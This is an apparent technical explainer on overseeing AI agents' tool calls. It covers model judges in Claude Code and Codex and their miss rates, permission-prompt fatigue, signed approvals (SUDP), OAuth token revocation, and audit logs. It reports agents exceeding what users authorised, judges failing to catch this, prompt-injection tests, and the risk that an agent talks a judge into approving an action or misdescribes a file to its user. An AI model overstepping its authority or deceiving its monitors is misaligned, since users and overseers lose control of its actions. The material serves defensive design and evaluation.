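Copilot Studio's administrators choose one error setting for a whole environment, which may contain many agents and tools, so they cannot choose a different setting for each row of this table. An organisation could still put the agents that send email or move money in a separate environment and set that one to fail closed.

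A system can also ask the user when an automated check fails. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a proxy that uses a language model to classify tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. If the model's output is invalid, its confidence is low or the request to it fails, the proxy shows the user a permission prompt, so an agent working overnight would have to wait for the user to respond.

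Guard models can often fail to give a valid answer. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested guard models on operations that were permitted in some contexts and forbidden in others. One of them, PolicyGuard, was limited to four output tokens and gave no valid label for 67 of 160 inputs. An enforcement point that allowed every call without a clear "block" would have let all 67 run.

### Delay and timeouts over a whole task

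Suppose a task takes 40 calls, one after another, and each waits for a check.

40 × 0.05 seconds = 2 seconds

40 × 1 second = 40 seconds

In a task that takes several minutes, the user would probably not notice a delay of 50 milliseconds per check, but she probably would notice one second per check. If the service is down and the system fails open after a one-second timeout, she waits 40 seconds longer and gets no protection.

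Occasional timeouts also add up. If each check independently has a 1% chance of timing out, the chance of at least one timeout in 40 calls is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

About a third of tasks would therefore include an unchecked call if the system failed open, or a blocked one if it failed closed. Skipping the check for calls that can do little harm is one way to reduce both delay and timeouts.

### Rare harm and false alarms

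Because harmful calls are rare, even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an organisation's agents make 100,000 calls, 10 of them harmful, and a model judge catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The judge would flag 9 harmful calls and about 1,000 harmless ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are true: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

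One of the 10 harmful calls gets through, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A person who had to review each alarm would soon learn to expect that the call was harmless. Catching all 10 harmful calls would barely change the share of alarms that are real, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of false alarms to about 100.

How much a false alarm disrupts the agent's work also depends on what happens after it. In Copilot Studio, a false alarm stops the agent. Other systems return the reason for the refusal to the agent, which can then try something else without involving the user.

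### Error rates of deployed judges

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, can run commands on a user's computer. Both companies have an interest in showing that their judges work. Their results may not carry over from coding agents to agents that send email or pay bills.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge with two stages. File reads and edits inside the user's project skip it. For most other actions, the first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's employees. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but also let through more actions the judge should have blocked.

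Anthropic tested the judge on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised. The two stages together missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not necessarily authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

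The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent could not persuade the judge to approve an action, and the results because they may contain injected instructions. For the email to Alice, this judge could flag an outside address the user never mentioned, but could not confirm that Alice's address came from the directory.

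Codex's judge gets more context. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it usually receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing information itself. It reviews only actions that need approval, such as those that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the judge approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

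| Judge | Test | Harmful actions missed | Other actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Real actions by Anthropic's employees | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of exceeding the user's request | 9.7% | Not tested |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injection attacks | 0.7% | Not tested |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | Not tested | 0.9% |

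If Anthropic's rates held for the 100,000 calls above, the judge would catch about eight of the 10 harmful ones and raise about 400 false alarms. The Codex figure for prompt injection covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The judge missed 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they considered many of the added cases too minor to block.

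A harder test gave a very different result for Claude Code. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a secondhand account of a study that used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as instructions to clean up branches or cancel jobs. Of the 142 actions that should have been blocked, 115 (81%) ran. Some never reached the judge, but the judge also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it reviewed. Another language model labelled the actions, with some human verification. Even allowing for labelling errors, the gap between the two results suggests that a judge's error rate depends heavily on how clearly users state what they want.

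Attacks may rarely succeed even without a judge, so a low success rate does not show that the judge caused it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average when the same models ran without the extra safeguards, so the judge had few successful attacks left to prevent.

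### How often people approve without scrutiny

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. Most of these prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. A better test is to show people a dangerous command and count how many refuse it.

Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid testers responded to permission prompts while working on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. During each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect, and the testers did not know that Anthropic was measuring their response to it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. A model judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

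The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than developers protecting their own work. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, which were probably easier for the judge to assess than the ambiguous requests in the BestHub account.

Many people stop reviewing actions altogether. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions begin with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports had both problems. Software that learns from a user's past approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may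 reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, not growing trust.

### What an approval request should display

Many approval prompts give people little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most production prompts display a raw command on one line. Some ask only whether to allow the action. Even when a prompt shows the command accurately, its effects can be unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

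For the email to Alice, a useful request would list every recipient, including hidden ones, and mark those outside the company. It would let the user read the message and open the exact attachment. It would also show where each address came from and warn that nobody can reliably recall the email. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action is recoverable, which would help users decide which requests deserve their attention.

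Some of this information is not in the call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a problem that agents add to older kinds of permission prompt. Sending a file to a supplier may look harmless unless the user knows that the agent has just copied salary figures into it. The host would have to supply that history, and it should not rely on the agent's account, because a compromised agent could describe the file as a routine update.

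### Tying approval to one operation with SUDP

A clear prompt doesn't help much if the assistant can add a recipient after the user approves the email. Keeping the mail token with a broker does not prevent this by itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites an analysis of one coding agent where another component held the token, but the arguments could still change between approval and execution.

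*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that uses a digital signature to tie the approval to the operation. A component called the custodian stores the encrypted mail token. The user registers an authenticator, such as a security key, which can sign approvals and produce the key that decrypts the token. The assistant has no access to the authenticator or the decryption key. Sending the summary would work as follows.

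1. The assistant gives the custodian a complete description of the email, which might look like this:

```
{
  "act": {
    "type": "use",
    "target": "mail-token",
    "scope": {
      "to": ["alice@example.com"],
      "bcc": [],
      "body_hash": "47b0...c3",
      "attachment_hash": "9f2c...e1"
    }
  },
  "bind": { "redeemer": "custodian" },
  "valid": { "expiry": "10:05", "multiplicity": 1 }
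}
```

2. The custodian generates a random value that works only once and expires within minutes. It sends this value and the description to the user's trusted device.
3. The device displays the whole operation. The display comes from the description that the user will sign, not from a summary by the assistant.
4. If she approves, her authenticator signs the value β defined below. It also produces the material from which her device derives the key that unlocks the token.
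5. Her device sends the signature and the key to the custodian over an encrypted channel that the assistant cannot read.
6. The custodian marks the random value as used, checks the expiry time, recomputes β from the description it has received and verifies the signature.
7. If everything matches, the custodian unlocks the token and sends the email. The assistant receives only the result.

The signed value is

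β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here o is the description of the operation, r is the random value, and H is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of its input. The label is fixed text that stops anyone from using the signature for a different purpose, and ‖ joins the values. If the assistant adds a recipient after step 4, H(o) changes, so β changes and the signature no longer matches. If it resubmits the original approval, the custodian refuses because r has already been used.

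Both sides must encode the description in exactly the same way, and the description and the display must both include every field that affects the result, such as blind-copy addresses. Someone who could read the custodian's memory while it was using the token could also steal the token, unless the custodian ran on specially protected hardware.

Yu and colleagues report that the protocol adds less than a millisecond per call, but the user will take much longer to respond. The protocol proves that her authenticator approved this email, not that she read it. If she usually approves prompts without reading them, she will sign a harmful operation as readily as a safe one.

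Other designs offer some of the same protection. *Approve What, Exactly?* describes one from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit that hashes the action, accepts each approval only once and blocks the call if validation fails. It also forbids developers from counting a language model's output as human approval. Another approach sends a detailed OAuth permission request to a separate device. This approach produces a bearer token instead of the user's signature over the details, and the user still has to trust the server that supplied the description.

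### Fewer approvals or narrower ones

An approval for one exact operation leaves the agent little room for misuse, but a task with 40 calls could require 40 approvals. SUDP also supports broader approvals. Its `multiplicity` field can permit one use or unlimited uses until the approval expires, and Yu and colleagues suggest unlimited use for low-risk repeated actions such as reading an inbox. One signature can also cover a list of operations if the user's device displays the whole list.

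Users may pay more attention when approving a plan than when approving each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the difference does not show that they are better at spotting danger in plans. A plan may also leave out details that the agent has yet to find, such as Alice's address.

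Yan tested whether people could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules in advance. In the study, 113 people without professional software experience supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

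The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. The group with rules also blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve every action and 14.5 points less than the group with the model.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The broad rules therefore caused few of the failures directly. Yan compared complete designs, so the results do not explain why people with rules approved more of the unwanted actions when asked.

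If a Codex user overrides the judge, OpenAI's system applies her approval only to the exact action the judge denied, and only for one retry. The judge also reviews that retry and can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

If the user gave standing permission for the searches, her only remaining decision would be whether to approve the finished email to Alice, just before the agent sends it.

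## Detecting, revoking and undoing after a call has run

Once the mail service has sent the email containing the summary, no approval or policy can stop it. Many organisations also can't find out about the email before then.

If the assistant and its mail connector both run in the agent provider's cloud, the call travels from the provider's data centre to the mail service's. It doesn't pass through the company's network or the user's laptop, so the company's firewall and the laptop's security software can't detect it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't interrupt the call either, because the connector uses an existing token and nobody logs in.

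Unless the provider lets the company route these calls through a gateway, the company has to rely on the mail service's records. It can download the service's logs, or connect a monitoring product that reads events through the service's API.

### In-line inspection and API-based monitoring

In-line inspection is a pre-execution check, whereas API-based monitoring is a post-execution control that works from the service's records.

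| | In-line inspection | API-based monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Calls covered | Those the company can route through the check | Those the service records, wherever they came from |
| Timing | Before the call runs | After the service has published the event |
| Effect on the current call | Can block or change it | None |
| Effect on later calls | Can block or change each one | Can stop them by revoking the token |
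| If the check breaks down | Calls stop or run unchecked | Calls continue as before |

Material Security sells a monitor of the second kind for Google Workspace and describes it in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. The product watches every application employees have connected through OAuth. Its risk score takes account of the vendor's reputation, the application's scopes and API calls, and the amount of sensitive data the connected account can reach. Suspicious signs include a sudden rise in data access, queries for unusual kinds of data and activity at odd hours. The organisation sets the score at which the product revokes a token automatically. If an important application shows only mild anomalies, the product refers the case to the security team.

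According to Material, the product can revoke a token before any harm occurs. This is possible if an application behaves oddly before it does anything harmful, but the call that triggers detection has already run. The article doesn't report detection rates, how quickly events arrive, or how quickly revocation takes effect.

A monitor of this kind is better at detecting a bulk export than a misdirected email. If the assistant normally sends 20 messages a day, one more message with an extra recipient does not look like a spike. A rule that checks for outside addresses could flag it, along with many legitimate messages.

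Material reports that 45% of the organisations it surveyed do nothing to monitor OAuth grants at scale, but it stands to benefit from that finding and does not give the sample size.

### Revoking a grant

A connector that no longer needs access can tell the authorisation server to cancel its token. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009), define the request, which for the mail connector might look like this:

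```
POST /revoke
Host: login.example.com
Authorization: Basic czZC...      // the connector's own credentials

token=45gh...dauz&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

The server confirms that it issued the token to this connector, then invalidates it. Servers that follow the standard must support revoking refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If a server supports both, revoking the refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant.

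A server that revokes an access token doesn't have to revoke the associated refresh token. If an investigator finds a suspicious access token in a log and has only that token revoked, the connector may be able to use its refresh token to get another. Some servers prevent this. Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint* describes a server that cancels all the client's tokens for that user and deletes the stored authorisation when either kind of token is revoked.

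A success code is weak evidence that revocation has worked. The server returns the same code for a token it never issued, so revoking a mistyped token also appears to succeed. Even when the correct token is revoked, the change may reach some of the provider's servers later than others.

RFC 7009 also allows only the client that holds a token to request its revocation. It is mainly meant to let an application clean up when a user logs out or uninstalls it, and Lodderstedt and colleagues write that they did not intend it as a general defence against token theft. A user who wants to cut off her assistant would normally use the mail provider's account settings instead, and her company's security team may need the provider's administrator controls.

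Revocation is more complicated when several agents share another agent. Two assistants might both be authorised to use the mail agent, and withdrawing one assistant's authority should not necessarily stop the other's work. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records delegation as a graph and removes individual links. An agent keeps its access while at least one independent, authorised path still leads to it.

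### Why a revoked access token may still work

The mail service can validate a signed token such as a JWT without contacting the authorisation server. Revocation changes neither the signature nor the expiry time, so the mail service may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

Some access tokens are self-contained, so a service can validate them without contacting the authorisation server that issued them. When RFC 7009 was written, revoking such a token immediately required a private arrangement between that server and the service. The RFC suggests issuing short-lived tokens instead. A more recent proposal has authorisation servers publish a compressed list of token statuses that services can check.

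With introspection, the mail service asks the authorisation server about the token instead. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662), specifies the reply for a revoked token:

```
{ "active": false }
```

The server should not add a reason, so the mail service cannot tell whether the token has expired, been revoked or never existed. The mail service should refuse the call in all three cases.

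Asking the authorisation server about every call adds delay and puts load on the server, so the mail service may reuse a stored answer. If it keeps answers for five minutes, a token can keep working for up to five minutes after it is revoked. Richer warns designers about this window and notes that highly sensitive services can turn caching off.

### Notifying services with CAEP

An authorisation server can also send the mail service a message when something changes, so the service does not have to keep checking. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines these messages, and a companion standard, the Shared Signals Framework, covers their delivery. The OpenID Foundation published final versions of both in September 2025, according to Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications*.

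Based on the examples by Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, a message about the user's session might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example.com",
  "aud": "mail.example.com",
  "iat": 1791366000,                      // message issued at 09:40
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "email",
    "email": "user@example.com"
  },
  "events": {
    ".../session-revoked": {
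      "event_timestamp": 1791365940,      // session revoked at 09:39
      "initiating_entity": "policy",
      "reason_admin": { "en": "Unusual volume of messages" }
    }
  }
}
```

The mail service could respond by refusing the user's existing tokens, even though their signatures are still valid. Another CAEP message reports a change in risk level between low, medium and high, which the service could use to restrict an agent without cutting it off. A third reports changes to credentials. Its standard credential types include passwords, certificates and security keys but not OAuth tokens, although the sender and receiver can agree on others.

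Support for CAEP does not guarantee a quick response to revocation. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July 2026 draft, sets minimum requirements for implementations. By default, the receiver collects messages periodically, though the sender can push them instead. The draft sets no maximum delay. An implementation also complies if it handles only one of three uses: revoked sessions, changed credentials or changes in whether a device meets security rules.

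Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a way for an outside party, such as a company's security tool, to request revocation of a user's tokens. The authorisation server must then revoke all her refresh tokens and make her log in again before issuing new ones. Revoking her access tokens is only recommended. The server's success code means only that revocation has begun, but the server can send a CAEP message when it is complete.

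The request applies to the user's whole account, so a company that used it to stop one assistant would also disconnect the user's other applications at that service. The request is defined in an Internet-Draft, whose February 2026 version was due to expire on 29 August.

### How many calls run before access ends

Suppose an agent starts making two harmful calls a second. The company receives the service's log five minutes later, and its security team takes another ten minutes to recognise the problem and revoke the grant.

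calls = rate × (log delay + response time + remaining token life)

If revocation takes effect at once, the remaining token life is zero:

2 × (300 + 600 + 0) = 1,800 calls

If the service accepts the access token for another 45 minutes:

2 × (300 + 600 + 2,700) = 7,200 calls

In this example, the remaining token life accounts for three quarters of the calls. Eliminating the log delay would prevent only 600 calls, whereas introspection without caching would prevent 5,400. Access tokens that lasted no more than five minutes would limit the total to 2,400. A rate limit of one call every ten seconds would reduce calls throughout the period, limiting the agent to 360 in the hour.

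The number of calls is a poor measure of harm because a single call can send a confidential file or export thousands of records. The assumed delays are also shorter than those in recent thefts.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to generate sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that connected the chatbot to customers' accounts at Salesforce and other services. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from those accounts. The thieves, not the chatbot, chose the calls, so the incident is evidence about the limits of revocation rather than agent misbehaviour.

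Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the theft began by 8 August and lasted until at least 18 August. The thieves first counted a company's customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported records. One published query could return up to 10,000 support cases. The tokens permitted these queries, so the thieves did not need a flaw in Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

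On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Administrators had to log in again to restore the connection, according to the advisory quoted in Cybernews' *Massive attack hits Salesforce users*. Salesloft announced that day that it had detected a security issue. Neither that announcement nor Google's report explains how Salesloft noticed the misuse.

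The announcement also did not indicate that anyone had stolen the tokens, as Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025) points out. A customer relying on it would have known to reconnect Drift, but not to check what the thieves had taken. Google published its warning on 26 August.

Stopping the Salesforce queries did not revoke Drift's tokens for other services, because each service issues its own tokens and must revoke them separately. On 9 August, the thieves had used tokens from the Drift Email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August. It revoked those tokens, disabled the integration and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security lists Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services involved.

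Revocation could not recover the copied records. The thieves searched them for passwords and for keys to Amazon and Snowflake accounts, which would keep working until their owners replaced them. Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves had deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived, so customers could still search them for evidence of what the thieves had taken.

Some companies can prevent a thief from using a stolen token at all. In *Secure by design*, Bradbury (2026), the security chief of Okta, which sells access-control products, credits network restrictions and other controls with helping to keep stolen tokens from working at the company during recent thefts from software suppliers. Like proof of possession, a network restriction makes a token less useful to a thief elsewhere, but it does not stop a harmful call from the connector's usual servers.

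### Thefts in 2026

The closest counterpart in 2026 is the breach at Context.ai, which makes an AI office suite. In March, the company found and blocked an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It later learned, partly from the hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that the attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, then reached some of Vercel's internal systems and some customers' credentials.

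Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. The employee had signed up independently with a work account and approved "Allow All" permissions, according to the security company Field Effect. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. Trend Micro's timeline includes a single-source report that on 10 April OpenAI had warned a Vercel customer about a leaked key.

The case shows that blocking an intruder does not cancel tokens the intruder has already copied. A company in Context.ai's position has to revoke every token the intruder might have reached, before it has evidence of misuse.

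In June, attackers used an old credential from an abandoned prototype to enter the systems of Klue, a market intelligence company. They installed code that collected customers' OAuth tokens, then used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce and other services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms via OAuth Tokens* names the security and device-management companies Huntress, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium among the victims. It also reports that ReliaQuest, a security company that did not use Klue, noticed the breach first and alerted Klue.

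Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports Huntress's timeline of the breach. The attackers entered on 11 June. On 13 June, Klue sent customers a general alert that did not identify those affected. Huntress employees received extortion emails on 16 June, and Salesforce announced on 17 June that it had disabled Klue's connection.

Delays calculated from these dates can replace the assumed ones in the earlier calculation. None of the accounts includes the call rate, so the last column still uses the illustrative rate of two calls per second.

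| Case | Start | Access ended | Delay | Calls at two a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, immediate revocation | | | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| Klue, Salesforce tokens | 11 June 2026 | By 17 June | Up to 6 days | 1.0 million |
| Drift, Salesforce tokens | 8 August 2025 | 20 August | 12 days | 2.1 million |
| Drift, Google email tokens | 9 August 2025 | By 28 August | Up to 19 days | 3.3 million |

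With delays this long, another 45 minutes of token life would add about half a per cent or less to the total. Short-lived access tokens matter most when an organisation detects misuse within minutes. They do little against a thief who can use a refresh token for days, so faster detection would have helped far more in these incidents.

A theft in October involved API keys instead of OAuth tokens. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, ran a service that stored customers' keys for AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Attackers gained access on 16 October, and the next day OpenCode told affected users to revoke and replace their keys. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports unauthorised charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000.

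Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* relays advice from the security company Safeguard that customers create replacement keys before revoking the old ones, then try each old key to confirm that the provider rejects it. Creating the replacements first keeps customers' software running but gives a thief more time to use the old keys. Trying the old keys would reveal a failed revocation even if the provider had returned a success code.

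### What repair can restore

Ending access stops later calls. What an organisation can do about the earlier ones depends on their effects.

| Effect | Possible repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted record | Restore it from a backup or the service's deleted items | Mistakes people made while it was missing |
| Changed record | Return to an earlier version | Legitimate later edits may be lost |
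| Payment | Ask the bank or the payee to return the money | The loss, if they cannot or will not |
| New account or permission | Remove it | Anything someone did with it in the meantime |
| Disclosed password or key | Replace it, so the copy stops working | Anything someone did with it before then |
| Disclosed document | Ask the recipient to delete it | Copies, and whatever the recipient has learned |

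Developers can make some tasks reversible by pairing each step with another that undoes it. If the task fails halfway, the software runs the undoing steps in reverse order. Suppose the assistant books a room, creates a calendar entry and emails the summary to the wrong person. The software can delete the entry and cancel the room, but it has no step that reverses the email. Zhou and Zhang say that these compensating actions cannot undo disclosure to outsiders.

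Reversing an agent's action takes another call, which also needs a credential. If a company revokes a connector's token first, the connector can no longer restore the records the agent deleted through it. But while the token stays active, the agent can do more damage, especially if it was misled by injected text that is still in its context. It is safer to revoke the token and have an administrator make the repairs with separate credentials.

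### Requests with an unknown outcome

Sometimes nobody knows whether there is anything to repair. Suppose the connection fails while the assistant is sending the summary.

1. At 9:40, the connector submits the email to the mail service with the identifier `e-31`.
2. Thirty seconds later, it has received no reply and stops waiting.
3. At 9:41, the user notices a wrong recipient and revokes the grant.
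4. At 9:42, the connector tries again, and the mail service refuses because the grant has been revoked.

The refusal at step 4 shows only that the second attempt failed. The mail service may have sent the first email before the user revoked the grant, may still have it in a queue, or may never have received it.

Zhou and Zhang explain that what revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed. Revoking the connector's token stops an email that the connector has not yet submitted. Once the mail service has accepted the message, only the mail service can cancel it, and revoking the token does not trigger a cancellation. After delivery, revocation has no effect on the recipient's copy.

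To find out what happened to `e-31`, someone has to ask the mail service or look for other evidence, such as a copy in the user's sent folder. A missing copy is not conclusive while the message could still be in a queue. The connector may be unable to make these checks itself, because the user has just revoked its access.

If the user restored the grant and the connector resubmitted `e-31`, the service could use duplicate detection to avoid sending the message twice, but it might not report whether the first attempt had succeeded.

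While the outcome of a request is unknown, Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorisation under which the agent submitted it. Repairs that depend on the outcome should also wait until it is known. If a company wrongly assumed that its agent had paid a supplier twice and deducted the second payment from the next invoice, it would underpay the supplier.

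## What logs show about actions, authority and intent

Suppose the assistant sent the approved summary to Alice and blind-copied an outside address. The company has to answer four questions from its records before it can decide what to repair and who was responsible.

- What did the agent do?
- Whose credential did it use?
- Which agent made the call, and for which task?
- Did the user mean this to happen?

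Investigators can normally answer the first question from the mail service's log, and the second from that log and the authorisation server's log together. The third requires records from the agent's side. The fourth is a question of intent attribution (establishing whose purpose an action served) and usually takes judgement as well as records.

### The email in four logs

Each component on the call's path keeps its own log. If the company had planned for an investigation, the entries for this email might look like this:

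```
HOST APPLICATION
  time        09:40:02
  user        user@example.com
  agent       assistant-3
  task        t-81
  request     "Send the approved summary to Alice"
  read        summary-final.pdf, comment-7, directory entry for Alice
  call        c-502, send_message

GATEWAY
  time        09:40:03
  agent       assistant-3
  task        t-81
  call        c-502
  recipients  alice@example.com, someone@outside.example
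  decision    allow, under rule 6 of policy version 14

AUTHORISATION SERVER
  time        09:12:40
  user        user@example.com
  client      mail-connector
  scope       mail.send
  token       tok-39

MAIL SERVICE
  time        09:40:04
  user        user@example.com
  agent       assistant-3
  task        t-81
  call        c-502
  token       tok-39
  action      sent message m-77
  recipients  alice@example.com, someone@outside.example
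```

The identifier `c-502` links three of the entries. The authorisation server issued the token 27 minutes before the email and has no record of the call, so an investigator has to use `tok-39` to link the server's entry to the mail service's entry. `tok-39` should be a label for the token, not the bearer token itself.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar fields for agents that call other agents. Its list includes identifiers for the workflow, the current task and the task that called it, along with both agents' identities, the scopes and the outcome. The list has no field for the call's arguments, so a log with only these fields would show that the assistant used a mail function but not who received the message.

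The policy version matters because someone may have changed rule 6 since the email went out. AgenticRei, the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, records the rule that matched, the issuers of any credentials the agent presented, and a hash of the whole policy. An investigator can use the hash to identify the rules in force at the time.

### When the agent is missing from the record

Many mail services would not receive the agent's name, the task or the call identifier. Without them, the mail service's log might contain these two lines:

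```
09:40:04  user@example.com  sent m-77  alice@example.com, someone@outside.example
09:52:10  user@example.com  sent m-78  alice@example.com
```

The assistant sent the first message and the user typed the second, but the log entries have the same form. Someone reading this log would reasonably conclude that the user had emailed the outsider herself.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that service logs often don't distinguish an agent's calls from the user's own actions. *AI Identity* (2026) attributes the problem partly to developers who use OAuth for agents without adapting it, so that the agent either reuses the user's token or relies on a broad, permanent API key. If the token had an `act` claim, the mail service could log the agent's name from it, but not the task. If the service logged only the connector's client identifier, the investigator could tell that the user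 had not typed the message, but might not be able to tell which agent sent it or for which task, because one connector may serve many of both.

The company's identity provider, where employees log in, may not record that an agent has been given access. Aaron Parecki of Okta told SC Media that the administrator's log shows the employee's sign-in but not the next step, in which the application grants a token to the agent. Most applications don't show administrators which agents have access, and the information is scattered across those that do. Okta sells a product that addresses this problem.

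The agent protocols provide little help with auditing. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) reports that MCP has no built-in audit function and that the Agent2Agent protocol supplies only an identifier for matching related messages. Platform logs can also have narrower gaps. For example, Copilot Studio logs no event for an outside security service's decision.

### Why times and traces cannot identify the task

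An investigator without a task identifier could look for an entry in the host's log from a second or two before the email. This works if the assistant was working on only one task at the time, but if it was working on several, the timing may match more than one.

Developers also use trace identifiers, which software passes from a request to any further requests it triggers. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a document, searches Slack, reads another document, posts to Slack and writes a report. Each action has its own trace. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, grouping them by tool gives two, and grouping them by trace gives five, and the logs are consistent with all three results.

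They also prove a general result. Let E be the logged events and R the true assignment of each event to the delegation that authorised it. If no logged field depends on R, then a different assignment R′ would have produced exactly the same logs. No analysis of those logs can therefore recover R, however sophisticated it is. (Another of their examples fails, because the two groupings it compares select the same three events, but the proof does not depend on it.)

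The remedy is to record the delegation when the call runs. Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that creates an identifier for each delegation, ties it to a logged-in user, and attaches it to every call. If the agent passes work to another agent, the gateway records which delegation the new one came from. If the identifier is missing, the gateway logs "unknown", so an investigator can tell a call with no known delegation from one the user made herself. The gateway treats any labels the agent supplies as unverified.

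An ordinary session identifier would not be enough, because one delegation may span several sessions if the agent retries or starts other agents. The identifier also does not show which earlier delegation each one came from.

Mishra and Sharad tested three simpler ways of grouping events on synthetic data with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. The most precise method recovered a median of only 6% and 4% of a delegation's events in two of three workflows. The others recovered nearly all of them but mixed in events from elsewhere, with median ambiguity scores between 130 and 107,718, where 1 is ideal. Their own model scores 1 by construction for every call that passes through the gateway, so the test measures the alternatives' failures but not how well the gateway would work in a company. Both researchers work for Splunk, a log-analysis company owned by Cisco.

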